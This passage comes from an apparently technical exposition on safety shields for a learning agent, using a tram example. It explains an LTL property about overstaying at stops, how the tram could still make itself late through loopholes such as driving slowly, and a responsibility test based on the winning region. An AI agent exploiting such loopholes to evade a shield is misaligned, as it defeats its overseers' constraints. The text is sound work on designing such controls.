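where "overstayed" means that the tram has remained at a stop longer than it needed to since it was last on schedule. This is still a safety property, so a shield can enforce it if its automaton remembers whether the tram has overstayed. A supervisor that receives only the facts of the current state would need this one added to its labels. But the formula closes only one loophole. A tram could also make itself late by driving slowly, and Alcaraz doubts that designers can foresee every such trick.

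His general test for responsibility covers tricks that nobody has foreseen, but an LTL formula can't express it. The test compares what the agent did with what it could have done, while a formula describes a single sequence of events. Another program would have to run the test and supply the result as a label.

A shield's designers could compute such a label from their existing model by finding the winning region for staying on schedule, which is the set of states from which the tram can guarantee punctuality. If the tram leaves that region, it has chosen to risk being late. The method would fail if the model allowed a traffic jam at any moment, because no state would then guarantee punctuality and the tram would never count as responsible for being late.
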